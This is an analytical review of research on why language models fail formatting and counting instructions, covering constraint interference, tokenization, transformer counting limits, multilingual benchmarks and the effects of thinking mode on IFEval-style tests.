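A more prominent instruction and a closing reminder brought compliance back to between 90% and 100%. But that prompt also left out the original writing task, so the model no longer had to carry the constraint from one task to another. In a separate trial with several constraints per prompt, the reminder was the only change and added just 1.7 to 5.8 points on average.

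That trial also tested a word count together with a number of bullet points. Their joint pass rate was 15 to 22 points below that of random pairs, and Mittal regards this as the clearest sign of interference between two particular constraints. Much of the gap reflects how hard the two constraints are separately:

| Model | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 72% | 71% |
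| DeepSeek | 65% | 58% |
| Llama | 93% | 80% |

The prediction is the product of each constraint's average pass rate across the prompts with several constraints. Only Llama falls well below it. With 60 prompts per model, a 13-point gap is probably more than chance, but it is weak evidence for a general conflict between two kinds of counting.

Constraints can also make models worse at the task itself. Mittal reports that a format constraint cut o4-mini's arithmetic accuracy from 93% to 27%, but these figures come from different tests. The 93% is an average over single tasks, including trivia and multiple-choice questions, while the 27% is for three arithmetic problems in one prompt. With one problem and a constraint, accuracy was 86%. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) has a better control. Models met over 94% of the constraints on average,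 but their score for solving the underlying task averaged only 84%. Making the prompt equally long without the constraint had almost no effect, so length alone doesn't explain the loss.

### From a banned comma to a missed length

In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found that banning a common word or punctuation mark can make a response much shorter. They gave models 40 questions, such as how vaccines work, and added one of eight bans. GPT-4o-mini's average response fell from 472 words to 216. The table shows how much of the original length three small models kept when they could not use commas or the word "the".

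| Model | Ban in the prompt | Free draft, then rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13% | 59% |

In the right-hand column, the model answered without the ban and then rewrote its answer to comply. This restored most of the length, so the models could usually write long answers without commas. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that the models plan a short answer from the start. As evidence, they predicted response length from the model's internal activity before it wrote anything, explaining 51% to 94% of the variation. Versions of the models without instruction training lost little quality under the same bans, and Qwen's improved slightly. The researchers therefore attribute the effect to instruction training, which they think ties good answers to a few familiar templates.

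By shortening answers, a lexical constraint could make a model miss a required length without any counting error. A typical GPT-4o-mini answer would satisfy "at least 400 words" without a ban and fail it with one. The same ban would make "at most 250 words" easier to satisfy, so the direction of the effect depends on the limit. But none of the prompts included a length constraint, and an explicit target might have prevented the shortening.

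Even if the effect persisted, the two constraints wouldn't necessarily fail in the same response. Llama and Qwen obeyed the comma ban in 99% and 98% of responses, so a response that missed the minimum length would usually still obey the ban. The phi coefficient between the two failures would then be close to zero even if the constraints interfered strongly.

### Correlations that change sign between models

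Purpura, Wang and colleagues looked for links between constraints in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, a January 2026 benchmark of 4,000 business-writing prompts. Each prompt has between 1 and 20 of 21 constraints, so each pair of constraints appears together in well over a thousand prompts. The published list includes only pairs that pass a threshold of 0.2. Of the 210 possible pairs, 12 pass it in each of the two Llama models and 64 pass it in Mixtral.

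Despite the similar name, these correlations are not comparable with Vasileva's phi values. The calculations probably used the partial scores that the verifiers assign before converting them to passes and failures. Qwen3 8B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet always put a required marker at the start, so pass/fail outcomes could not produce the listed correlations between that constraint and others. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between using lists and keeping the text to two or three paragraphs is 0.796, but with pass rates of 42% and 99%, phi could be no higher than about 0.1. The calculations also combine light and heavy loads, which can create correlations by itself.

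The signs of the correlations are still informative. Scores for the opening marker and valid JSON correlate at −0.531 in Qwen and +0.625 in Claude. A marker placed before the first brace makes the JSON invalid, which could explain a conflict, but Claude's result shows that the two instructions don't always conflict. Length and format aren't consistently linked either. The correlation between lists and a short body is strong in Gemini and Qwen (0.585) but below the 0.2 threshold in both Llama models, Claude and Mixtral. Both verifiers split the text at line breaks, so a shared output feature may explain the link where it occurs.

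In five of the seven models, including the required keywords conflicts with readability. It correlates with worse readability scores, with coefficients between −0.278 and −0.337. The readability formula penalizes long words, and the required keywords include "noise cancellation", "flexibility" and "mindfulness".

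## How far tokenization and weak counting explain the failures

Models miss exact word counts even when a prompt asks for nothing else, so conflicts between instructions can't explain those misses. The usual explanation is that models process tokens instead of individual letters, that tokens don't match words one to one, and that a model has to keep a running count using a fixed number of layers. If this is right, models should have great trouble with letter-frequency constraints and very little with JSON.

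### One sentence as letters, words and tokens

Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens and replaces each token with a number. Most tokenizers merge characters that often occur together, so common words tend to be single tokens. The table shows one way to split "The keeper sold strawberry jam." Real tokenizers differ, and some have a single token for "strawberry".

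| Word | Letters | Tokens | Letter "r" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 3 | The | 0 |
| keeper | 6 | keeper | 1 |
| sold | 4 | sold | 0 |
| strawberry | 10 | str, aw, berry | 3 |
| jam. | 3 | jam, full stop | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 8 | 4 |

The model receives eight numbers, and the number for "berry" doesn't encode its spelling. The model looks up a vector for each token, which is a long list of values learned in training. That vector may record that "berry" contains two r's if the training text included enough spelled-out words, but this isn't guaranteed. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, call this knowledge of a token's letters "token awareness". A model that lacks it for "str", the first token of "strawberry", will miscount the r's in the word even if it adds perfectly.

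The same problem affects word counts, but less severely. The model's position signal reaches eight at the full stop, but a verifier that splits the text at spaces counts five words. Converting the token count to a word count requires identifying which tokens begin a new word. Dividing by a fixed ratio doesn't work, because plain prose may have barely more tokens than words, while a text full of names and technical terms has many more.

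### Why a running total is hard to carry

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens into the current one by taking a weighted average of their vectors.

Suppose a model counted words by adding one at a time. At the first word, layer 1 could store a total of 1. The computation at the second word can only use what a lower layer has already produced, so layer 2 would have to add 1 to that total and store a 2. Each further word needs another layer, so a model with 80 layers could count no more than 80 words this way. Zhang and colleagues conclude that transformers can't count reliably using only their internal state. Writing the running total as text would get around this limit, which is one reason to expect thinking mode to help.

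But a model doesn't have to count one item at a time. Attention covers the whole text so far, so a single layer could estimate what share of the tokens begin a word and multiply it by the current position. In the example, five of the eight tokens begin a word, and 5/8 × 8 = 5. The fixed number of layers therefore rules out only item-by-item counting. How precise the estimate can be remains open.

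### The 2024 letter-counting experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of tokenization by changing the format of the input while keeping the tokenizer fixed. They generated random strings of the letters a and b, and asked GPT-4o mini how many a's each string contained. When the letters run together, the tokenizer merges two to four of them into each token. Separators between the letters break up these groups, and putting each letter in quotation marks, with commas between them, gives every letter its own token. The model either answered at once or wrote a running total after each item. They measured each accuracy on 1,000 strings.

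| How the letters appear | 10–20 letters, immediate answer | 10–20 letters, step by step | 30–40 letters, immediate answer | 30–40 letters, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run together | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Spaces between them | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Commas and spaces | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

On long strings, splitting the letters into separate tokens made a large difference only when the model could also keep a written total. With a written total, splitting raised accuracy from 2.0% to 56.1% (right-hand column), which is why people often cite this experiment as proof that tokenization is to blame. When the model had to answer immediately, splitting raised accuracy only from 6.4% to 7.9%, little better than guessing. Being unable to see individual letters and having no running total were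 both obstacles, and removing just one of them achieved little.

The errors fit this account. When the letters were run together, all of GPT-4o mini's mistakes on the longest strings were undercounts, as one would expect if it overlooked letters inside merged tokens. When the letters were in separate tokens, most mistakes were off by one to three.

Tokenization does not explain all the results. Zhang and colleagues also tested strings of 80 to 100 letters drawn from z, b, r and e. Even when every letter had its own token, the model counted z correctly in 61.6% of strings and e in only 51.9%. They suspect that the vectors of common letters carry more unrelated information, since "a", for example, is also a word. Using the step-by-step method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted the a's correctly in 50.6% of the longest run-together strings, compared with 2.0% for GPT-4o mini. Claude did best when commas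 and spaces separated the letters (91.4%), ahead of its 87.3% when every letter had its own token.

Both models are long out of date. The strings also contain fragments, such as "abaa", that are rare in training text. A model has had little chance to learn how these are spelled, whereas it has probably seen "berry" in many contexts. The experiment may therefore overstate how much tokenization hides the spelling of normal words.

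### When a transformer can count exactly

In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) asked how large a transformer must be to count exactly. In their main task, the transformer must output how many times the last token of a sequence appears in that sequence. For the sequence a a b b a c c d a, the answer is 4.

Counting how often a token appears is easy if every token in the vocabulary has its own dimension. With four tokens, "a" could be (1, 0, 0, 0), "b" could be (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. If a nine-token sequence contains four "a"s, the average of its vectors could be (4/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9), and multiplying the first value by nine gives the count of "a". The model also needs the sequence's length because attention averages the vectors instead of adding them. Writing the sequence twice would double the count but leave the average unchanged.

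Real vocabularies have far more tokens than the vectors have dimensions, so the vectors overlap, and the value for one token includes small contributions from others. Yehudai and colleagues prove that when the vocabulary size is at least twice the number of dimensions, the error of this method on some inputs grows at least as fast as the square root of the text's length.

Another way for the model to count a token is to attend only to copies of it. If there are four copies, each receives a quarter of the attention, and the model can recover the count by inverting 1/4. The inversion is harder for large counts because the gap between successive fractions shrinks, from about 0.17 between 1/2 and 1/3 to about 0.0001 between 1/99 and 1/100. The part of the network that does the inversion has to grow in proportion to the length of the text.

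Yehudai and colleagues also give a lower bound on the worst error of a transformer with any number of layers. For N copies of one token followed by the token to count, the bound is

N/2 − (HK₁K₂)^L × R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

Here m is the size of the vocabulary, d the number of dimensions, L the number of layers, H the number of attention heads per layer, and R the maximum length of a token's vector. K₁ and K₂ limit how strongly parts of the network can amplify a difference between two inputs.

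They conclude that a vocabulary larger than the number of dimensions makes exact counting "practically unlearnable". Their bound doesn't support this for models of realistic size. It says that among m vectors of length R or less in d dimensions, two must be at most 2R/(m^(1/d) − 1) apart. But any two such vectors are at most 2R apart anyway, so the bound adds nothing until m exceeds 2^d. Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, which puts m far below 2^4096, a number with more than 1,200 digits. The dependence on length survives this objection, because the network still has to amplify the difference between two tokens more as the number of copies grows to get the count right.

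The experiments are better evidence for crowding, though only in tiny models. Yehudai and colleagues trained transformers with 16 to 64 dimensions to count tokens, using vocabularies of 16 to 512. Errors grew steadily with the vocabulary until the models did no better than guessing. Adding dimensions or layers only raised the vocabulary size at which this happened. Models trained on sequences of 50 tokens also failed on longer ones.

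Training made a large difference among four pretrained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. When they had to answer immediately, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 got much worse as the sequences grew longer. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 also lost accuracy with length, but their errors were far smaller, which Yehudai and colleagues attribute to training on code, mathematics and synthetic logic problems. All four models are transformers, so the architecture can't explain the difference.

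### Counts inside a working model

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) also looked for counts inside a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older small model from Anthropic. They studied how it continues text with a fixed line width, using ordinary prose in which they had replaced the original line breaks with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The prompt never stated the width, but by the third line Haiku assigned high probability to line breaks in the right places.

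Haiku finds the space left on a line by adding up the lengths of the tokens since the last break and comparing the sum with the width of the earlier lines. If the next word is too long for that space, it starts a new line. Tokens therefore don't hide everything about letters, because Haiku had learned how many characters its tokens contain.

Gurnee and colleagues measured this internal count with probes, which are simple statistical models that estimate a quantity from a network's activity. One probe explained 98.5% of the variation in the number of characters on the line. Another had a typical error of five characters. If such errors follow a normal distribution, the probe would be exactly right only about 8% of the time. An error of that size is often small enough for deciding whether a word fits, but too large for writing exactly 250 characters. Both probes used an early layer, and later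 layers may be more precise. The features that track position also respond to wider ranges as the count rises, so larger counts are less exact.

A probe can find information that a model never uses. To rule this out, Gurnee and colleagues replaced Haiku's internal count at the end of a 42-character line with the pattern for other lengths, which changed whether it broke the line. A follow-up study, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, repeated the test in open-weight models and found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model places line breaks. Training is again a plausible reason, since text with fixed line widths is common on the internet, while responses written to an exact number of words are rare.

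### What the explanation predicts for each constraint

Tokenization and weak counting should hurt letter-frequency instructions most, because the model must know how every token is spelled and keep a count that can reach 60 or more. A word count requires only the boundaries between words, but the total is often in the hundreds. Sentence and paragraph counts should be easier, since punctuation and blank lines are visible in the tokens and the totals are small. Keyword totals are also small, and a fixed ending requires no counting. JSON requires matching braces, but a simple object has only one or two levels to track.

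Even if tokenization causes no trouble, larger totals are harder to hit exactly. If a model's estimate of any total had a standard error of 3%, the error for 100 words would be three words, and the model would hit the exact number about 13% of the time. It would succeed about 32% of the time for 40 uses of a letter, and almost always for five sentences. A limit such as "at least 100 words" would also be easy, because the model could aim for 110. The same imprecision in counting can therefore produce very different pass rates.

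The table compares the predictions with the average results from two studies of IFEval's constraint types. The figures from Dussolle and colleagues cover eight models and up to four languages, and those from Dong and colleagues cover six later models in English.

| Constraint | Predicted effect | Dussolle and colleagues | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter frequency | Large | 71.2% | 74.2% |
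| Number of words | Moderate | 82.2% | 89.7% |
| Keyword frequency | Small | 85.2% | 93.1% |
| Number of sentences | Small | 76.4% | 86.2% |
| Number of paragraphs, and first word of one of them | Small | 67.6% | 82.5% |
| Valid JSON | Almost none | 67.5% | 92.5% |
| Fixed closing phrase | Almost none | 91.3% | 93.3% |

The letter-frequency results in both studies fit the explanation that tokenization and weak counting cause the failures, but the JSON result in the first study doesn't. Tokenization and weak counting should have almost no effect on either JSON or a closing phrase, so they can't explain why JSON scored 24 points lower than the closing phrase.

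Models followed sentence-count instructions less often than word-count instructions, the reverse of the prediction. Dussolle and colleagues left Japanese out of their word counts, but the same pattern appears in the English results. IFEval mostly sets either a minimum or a maximum for each count, not both, so imprecise counting should have little effect on either result. Some of the difference may come from the verifier splitting sentences incorrectly.

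Imprecise counting explains well the order of difficulty among exact totals. Vasileva's models rarely hit an exact word count, but they almost always produced the right number of sentences or paragraphs when that was the only instruction. Imprecise counting doesn't explain why they did much worse on sentence and paragraph counts when other instructions were added, since the totals were no larger.

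Tokenization may also affect instructions that involve no counting. In Dussolle and colleagues' results, every French response required to be all lowercase passed, compared with 73.4% of those required to be all capitals. Words in capitals usually break into more tokens, but they are also rarer in training text, and either could explain the difference.

### Testing the explanation in other languages

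Tokenizers merge character sequences that are common in the text used to build them, so an English word is often one token, while a word in Tamil or Telugu script may take several. If this splitting caused most failures, scores should fall most in those scripts, and mainly on constraints that involve letters and words.

The eight models that Dussolle and colleagues tested averaged 85.5% in English, 87.4% in Spanish, 86.0% in French and 70.3% in Japanese. Most of the Japanese shortfall comes from instructions that exist only in the Japanese set, so the low score is weaker evidence for the prediction than it seems. On the instruction types shared with English, OpenAI's o1 scored 84.8% in Japanese, close to its 86.7% on the English benchmark.

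These are some of the constraints specific to one language:

| Constraint | Language | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| "ñ" a set number of times | Spanish | 0.0% |
| No katakana | Japanese | 14.3% |
| No hiragana | Japanese | 35.7% |
| No "œ" or "ç" | French | 60.2% |
| Minimum or maximum number of characters | Japanese | 89.3% |

Dussolle and colleagues suggest that tokenizers which work on single bytes could show why constraints on characters and scripts are so hard, but their own examples point to other causes. Japanese uses katakana for most foreign loanwords, so banning it means finding other words for everyday things. Grammatical endings are written in hiragana, and ordinary prose is almost impossible without it. Neither ban requires counting, and the one constraint in the table that requires a large count, the number of characters, has the highest pass rate, although its limits are one-sided.

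The score of zero for "ñ" comes from only four prompts. One of them asked for nine words containing the letter, and o1 wrote a short paragraph with only two, an error too large to be a slip in counting. Dussolle and colleagues contrast this with an English prompt that asks for at least 60 uses of "c", but "c" is so common that almost any long English text will meet that minimum. A Spanish writer has to look for words with "ñ".

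*MAXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested five older models in 23 languages, with partial credit for some near misses. Scores followed how much text and software exists for a language more closely than they followed its script. Quechua, written in the Latin alphabet, had the lowest average, 46.5%. Zulu and Malagasy, also written in the Latin alphabet, averaged about 62%, the same as Tamil and Telugu. Georgian, which has its own script, reached 65.8%.

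Liu and colleagues then gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the instructions in English but still required answers in the original language. Its average for the eight languages with the fewest resources rose from 31.5% to 52.7%, a gain of 21 points, which is more than half of the 37-point gap between these languages and the best-resourced ones. The answers were in the same scripts as before, so the way the output is split into tokens can't explain the gain. Tokenization might still have made the original prompts harder to interpret.

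The most recent of these benchmarks is *IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026). It translated IFEval into 14 South Asian languages and compared 321 prompts that were correct in all of them. The table gives joint pass rates.

| Model | English | Average of 14 languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.4% | 25.8% | 39.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.2% | 72.8% | 14.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 65.1% | 26.1% | 39.0 |
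| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2% | 76.1% | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.5% | 60.6% | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.6% | 72.0% | 19.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 90.0% | 5.3 |

The small and large Qwen3 models share a tokenizer, as do the two Gemma models, yet the gap is about 25 points smaller in the larger model of each family. Larger models may be better at working around awkward tokens, or at counting. The two Llama models have the same tokenizer and the same number of layers and dimensions, so comparing them also rules out model size. Further training alone raised the average for the 14 languages by 11 points and the English score by only 3.

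The breakdown by category is of limited use because the categories mix different kinds of instruction. Jayakumar and colleagues report that models hold up well on format and struggle to include keywords, but three of the five types in their format group require a count, and their keyword group also contains fixed endings and letter frequency. The gap between Hindi and English was 11 to 16 points in each of the keyword, format, length and language groups, whereas tokenization should have hurt length more than format. The largest gap, 28 points, was for Hindi prompts that asked for an English response with rules about capital letters. Those responses consist of English tokens, so tokenization cannot be the cause. Many models answered in Hindi or ignored the rule about capitals.

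Translation also changes the constraints. In a language where nouns and verbs take many endings, a natural sentence may need a form of the keyword that the verifier doesn't accept. This makes keywords harder to include and easier to avoid, which is the pattern Jayakumar and colleagues found. Different word order can make it nearly impossible to start a response with a given word. Verifiers also need different software to find words and sentences in different languages, and the amount of training text varies widely between languages.

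### Counting a text and controlling a count

In the letter-counting experiment and the tests by Yehudai and colleagues, the model receives a finished text and has to give a number. To meet a constraint such as "exactly 100 words", it has to write the text itself while tracking the total so far, comparing it with the target, and planning an ending that fills the remaining words. Haiku's line breaks require the same steps, but the plan covers only the next word. To finish on the hundredth word, a model may need to plan the whole last sentence.

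The length predictions by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues are some evidence that models plan overall length, but their best result, which explained 94% of the variation, is far from exact control. If response lengths had a standard deviation of 150 words, the typical error would be about 37 words (150 × √0.06). The predictions also don't show that the model uses the information as a plan, since a probe could pick up that some questions call for longer answers than others. Gurnee and colleagues had stronger evidence for line breaks, because changing the internal count changed what Haiku did.

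Keeping to a required count can be easier than counting a finished text. A model can write five sentences by making one point in each, or stay safely below a maximum, without keeping an exact tally. Similarly, a ban on using any word twice can be easier to follow while writing than to check afterwards. To check a finished text, the model has to find out whether any word repeats. Yehudai and colleagues prove that, to detect a repeated token, a one-layer transformer needs a capacity that grows with the length of the text or the size of the vocabulary, whichever is smaller. While writing, the model only has to compare its next word with the words already there, and attention is well suited to that search.

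Control can also fail when counting isn't the problem, as with o1's two words containing "ñ". Asking a model for the word count of a response it has just written could help separate control failures from counting failures. Suppose it was asked for 100 words and wrote 104. If it reports 104, it can count the text but didn't control its length. If it reports 100, it has probably miscounted, as GPT-4 sometimes did when judging finished responses for InFoBench.

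## What changes when a model thinks before answering

If constraints fail because models have nowhere to keep a count, a reasoning trace should improve performance on the counting constraints and leave the others roughly unchanged. The cleanest test is to switch thinking on and off in the same model. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, did this on IFEval with five sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba.

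### The same weights with thinking on and off

Both modes use the same weights and prompt. To turn thinking off, the software starts the model's reply with an empty thinking block, so the model continues as if it had already finished thinking. Senthil Kumar deleted the reasoning trace before scoring, and always took the most probable token so that random sampling wouldn't add differences. The table gives joint pass rates, then the share of prompts whose result changed.

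| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Fail to pass | Pass to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 62.5% | 59.0% | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.0% | 70.6% | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.0% | 73.8% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 76.5% | 76.0% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76.2% | 73.9% | 4.6% | 6.8% |

Thinking lowered the overall score by 0.55 to 3.52 points. Even the largest drop, where 64 prompts went from pass to fail and 45 from fail to pass, was just short of statistical significance, although all five models' scores fell. Between 10% and 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail, far more than the average scores suggest.

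Some of those switches would probably have happened with any small disturbance, since results also varied when Dong and colleagues reran unchanged prompts. There is no such baseline for Qwen3, so we don't know how many switches thinking caused. A consistent shift in one direction within a particular type of constraint would be better evidence of its effect.

### Which constraints gain and which lose

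Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 instruction types into three groups according to how Qwen3's performance on them changed. The table also divides each group by whether the verifier has to count something.

| Group | Needs a tally | Needs no tally |
|---|---|---|
| "Planning": tends to gain | Words; letter frequency; highlighted sections; placeholders; paragraphs with a set first word | None |
| "Precision": loses | None | All capitals; all lowercase; no commas; quotation marks around the response; fixed ending; repeated prompt; two separated responses; postscript; response language |
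| "Neutral": no stable change | Sentences; paragraphs; keyword frequency; bullet points; words in capitals; sections | JSON; title; forbidden words; required keywords; choice from fixed answers |

Averaged over all checks in the five models, the Planning group gained 5.3 points, the Precision group lost 8.5, and the Neutral group gained 0.6. So instructions that supposedly fail together respond differently to thinking. Word counts improve, fixed endings get worse, and JSON and keyword frequency stay about the same. A lack of space for counting could explain the gains, but it can't explain why a model starts using forbidden commas when it has more space.

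The constraints that require counting don't all improve together either. Of the 11 types, five improved and six showed no stable change. IFEval doesn't test exact word counts, so these gains are weak evidence about them.

For Qwen3, the grouping is partly circular. An instruction type entered the Precision group only if it consistently got worse, so the group's decline is not a separate finding. The group names also came after the results. Sentence count is in the Neutral group only because it didn't improve, even though planning five sentences takes as much foresight as planning 100 words.

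The circularity matters more for the gains than for the losses. If a type had no real tendency and the five models were independent, it would fall in all five about 3% of the time, so we'd expect fewer than one such type out of 25. Nine types fell in all five. The models aren't fully independent, because they answered the same prompts, but nine is still hard to attribute to chance. The Planning group had a looser rule, which admitted a type if it seemed to involve planning and held steady or rose in most sizes. A type with no real tendency would hold steady or rise in most sizes about half the time.

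The three groups therefore need to be tested on other models. Senthil Kumar applied them unchanged to four models from Tencent's Hunyuan family. The table shows the change in points when thinking is on.

| Model | Joint pass rate | Planning | Precision | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan 1.8B | +1.7 | +20.1 | −9.6 | +4.1 |
| Hunyuan 4B | +3.3 | +16.0 | −5.3 | +1.6 |
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.0 | +10.6 | −9.2 | +1.6 |
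| Hunyuan A13B | +1.5 | +16.1 | −7.4 | +3.3 |

The split reappears in all four Hunyuan models, although thinking affected their overall scores differently. It lowered Qwen3's but left theirs level or higher. This is much better evidence than the Qwen3 result, since nothing about Hunyuan influenced the grouping. But it still comes from one company's models, tested on the same 541 prompts with one run each. The group figures average over constraint types, so a type with few prompts counts as much as one with many. This makes the exact size of the gains less certain than their direction.

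### Whether longer answers explain the losses

A longer answer has more places for a stray comma or capital letter. Qwen3's median answer lengths changed little when thinking was on, ranging from 9 words shorter to 16 words longer. The averages rose by 11 to 67 words, so a minority of answers must have become much longer.

Senthil Kumar then kept only the pairs in which the two answers had similar lengths.

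| Pairs kept | Share of all pairs | Planning | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | +5.3 | −8.5 |
| Lengths within 30% | 58% | +4.5 | −1.6 |
| Lengths within 20% | 43% | +3.6 | −1.8 |
| Lengths within 10% | 24% | +4.7 | −2.3 |

Removing pairs whose answers differ in length shrinks the loss on exact forms from 8.5 points to about 2, while the gain on the Planning group remains. At the 20% threshold, the removed pairs must have lost about 14 points. In many of these pairs, the failure could have caused the change in length, so the comparison doesn't show that length causes most of the loss. A model that fails to repeat the prompt writes a shorter answer, and so does one that gives a single response when two were required. Removing pairs with different lengths removes those failures too. Senthil Kumar therefore treats the comparison as a robustness check and doesn't claim that it isolates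 the effect of length.

A few of the very long answers may also be scoring errors. The study found valid traces for 3,868 of the 4,170 checks on Qwen3 and doesn't explain the remaining 7%. If some of those traces were cut off before their closing marker, the step that deletes complete traces would have left the reasoning in the scored text. Ordinary reasoning breaks a comma ban, an all-lowercase rule and a fixed ending together, while easily satisfying a minimum word count. The modest rise in average length means there can't have been many such cases unless the output limit was short. But there was no length check on Hunyuan, so its result doesn't rule this error out.

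### What the models write about a constraint

If thinking helps because the model works on the constraint, responses whose traces are more relevant to it should pass more often. To measure relevance, Senthil Kumar cut each trace into overlapping windows and used a small model built for web search to score how well each window matched the constraint's wording. Each trace received the score of its best-matching window. In a check on 50 examples, the true constraint scored higher than a randomly chosen one 49 times, so the measure picks out text about the right constraint.

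Relevance barely predicts success. Its correlation with passing was about 0.02 for the Planning group, −0.05 for Precision and 0.15 for Neutral, and even the Neutral correlation accounts for only about 2% of the variation. A second measure of relevance gave 0.21 for Precision, so the sign of that group's correlation depends on the measure used.

In the Planning group, thinking turned 73 failures into passes and 39 passes into failures. The checks that failed only with thinking had the most relevant traces, with an average score of 2.82, compared with 0.99 for checks that passed in both modes. One plausible reason is that models write most about the constraints that are hardest for them, in which case a relevant trace is partly a sign that the constraint is hard.

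One published trace comes from a prompt that asked Qwen3 1.7B for two poems with at least 300 words in total. In the trace, the model planned 150 words for each poem but did not draft them or count any words, though it had space to do both. It ended its answer with a note giving the length as 300 words, but the answer was actually 247 words long.

In the second, Qwen3 4B had to write an evaluation rubric for an employee called Clarissa, using the letter "i" fewer than six times. In its trace, the model checked the planned headings one by one. It first found an "i" in "Growth", then corrected itself by spelling the word out. It miscounted words it didn't spell out, finding an "i" in "Teamwork" and none in "Reliability", which has three. Its final total covered only the headings. The model reported five uses in an answer that had 69.

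Senthil Kumar calls both cases an "execution gap", meaning the model attends to the rule but doesn't follow it in the answer. That fits the poems, but the rubric looks more like miscounting within the trace, which matches Zhang and colleagues' letter-counting experiment, where accuracy depended on writing each letter as a separate token. Even a correct count of the headings wouldn't have been enough, because the model then wrote a full rubric in ordinary vocabulary.

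### Copying activity from a successful run

Senthil Kumar also used activation patching, which copies one piece of a model's internal activity from a successful run into a failing run and lets the failing run continue. If the response now passes, the copied piece presumably carried something the failing run lacked.

The experiment used four Qwen3 sizes and only constraints whose result changed between the modes with and without thinking. For the Planning group, it copied activity from the run with thinking into the run without thinking. For the Precision group, it copied activity in the opposite direction. Each patch replaced the output of one component in one layer while the model was reading the prompt. The model then wrote a new response from the start.

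| Group | Changed results tested | Restored by at least one patch | Share of patches that worked, among those restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 59 | 31% | 77% |
| Precision | 156 | 52% | 78% |

Averaged over all patches, Precision led at every model size, by 8 points in the smallest model and about 30 in the 14B model. Senthil Kumar takes this to mean that a model often has what it needs for exact forms once it has read the prompt, while the gains on counting depend more on the work it does in the reasoning trace.

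That interpretation has a serious problem. The input is the same in both modes until the reply begins, when the "off" setting adds an empty thinking block. This kind of model computes its activity at each token from that token and the ones before it, so its activity over the shared text should be identical in both modes. The patches covered only the shared text, so they should have replaced each value with an equal one, apart from rounding.

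If so, the restored responses need another explanation. A rounding difference can change a single token and, through it, the rest of the response, so some of the original failures might not have recurred in a second run. This would explain why it made almost no difference which component or layer supplied the patch, and why, when a response could be restored at all, more than three-quarters of the patches restored it. It could also explain the gap between the groups, because the patched runs for Precision had thinking on, and a long trace has more tokens that a tiny difference could change. Repeating the failed runs without a patch would show how many recover anyway. Until someone does that, the patching result adds little to the case for two separate mechanisms.

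### Reasoning on request

Earlier work mostly tested a cruder form of thinking, in which ordinary models were prompted to reason step by step. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to write their reasoning under one heading and their answer under another. IFEval scores fell for every model listed except Mixtral 8x7B, and Llama 3 8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%. Scores also fell on ComplexBench, which includes chained and conditional instructions.

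The losses were much smaller when the reasoning was built in. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval without its thinking mode and 90.2% with it, a difference of about three of the 834 constraints. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 83.3% and the related DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2%, but those two also differ in training.

Li and colleagues read through all 541 IFEval prompts and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench, and sorted the cases where reasoning changed the result into four patterns:

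- Reasoning helps with structure, such as valid JSON or quotation marks around the response.
- It helps with unusual wording, such as using the letter "q" six times or leaving out a final full stop.
- It hurts when the model concentrates on content and neglects a simple rule, such as a word limit or an all-lowercase response.
- It hurts when the model adds something helpful that breaks a rule, such as an English explanation in a response that must be entirely in another language.

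These patterns agree only partly with the Qwen3 results. Reasoning helped with quotation marks here, but Qwen3 did worse on them in thinking mode. Reasoning can also both help and hurt on the same constraint, such as a fixed ending. In one example, a cover letter had to end with a telephone number and nothing after it. Claude 3.7 added a full stop without reasoning and left it out with reasoning. But Li and colleagues also list adding text after a required ending as a typical harm of reasoning. They don't say how often each pattern occurred, so their examples don't show which effect is more common.

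Both detailed examples of harm are also doubtful. One prompt asked for a haiku in Italian without commas. The haiku has none, but Li and colleagues counted it as a failure because the reasoning before it contained commas. The other prompt banned commas and asked the model to repeat the whole request first. With reasoning, Claude broke the ban because it repeated more of the request, including a sentence that contains a comma. Without reasoning, it left that sentence out and passed. If the scoring often included the reasoning text, part of the measured decline is an artifact, which would mainly affect exact-format instructions.

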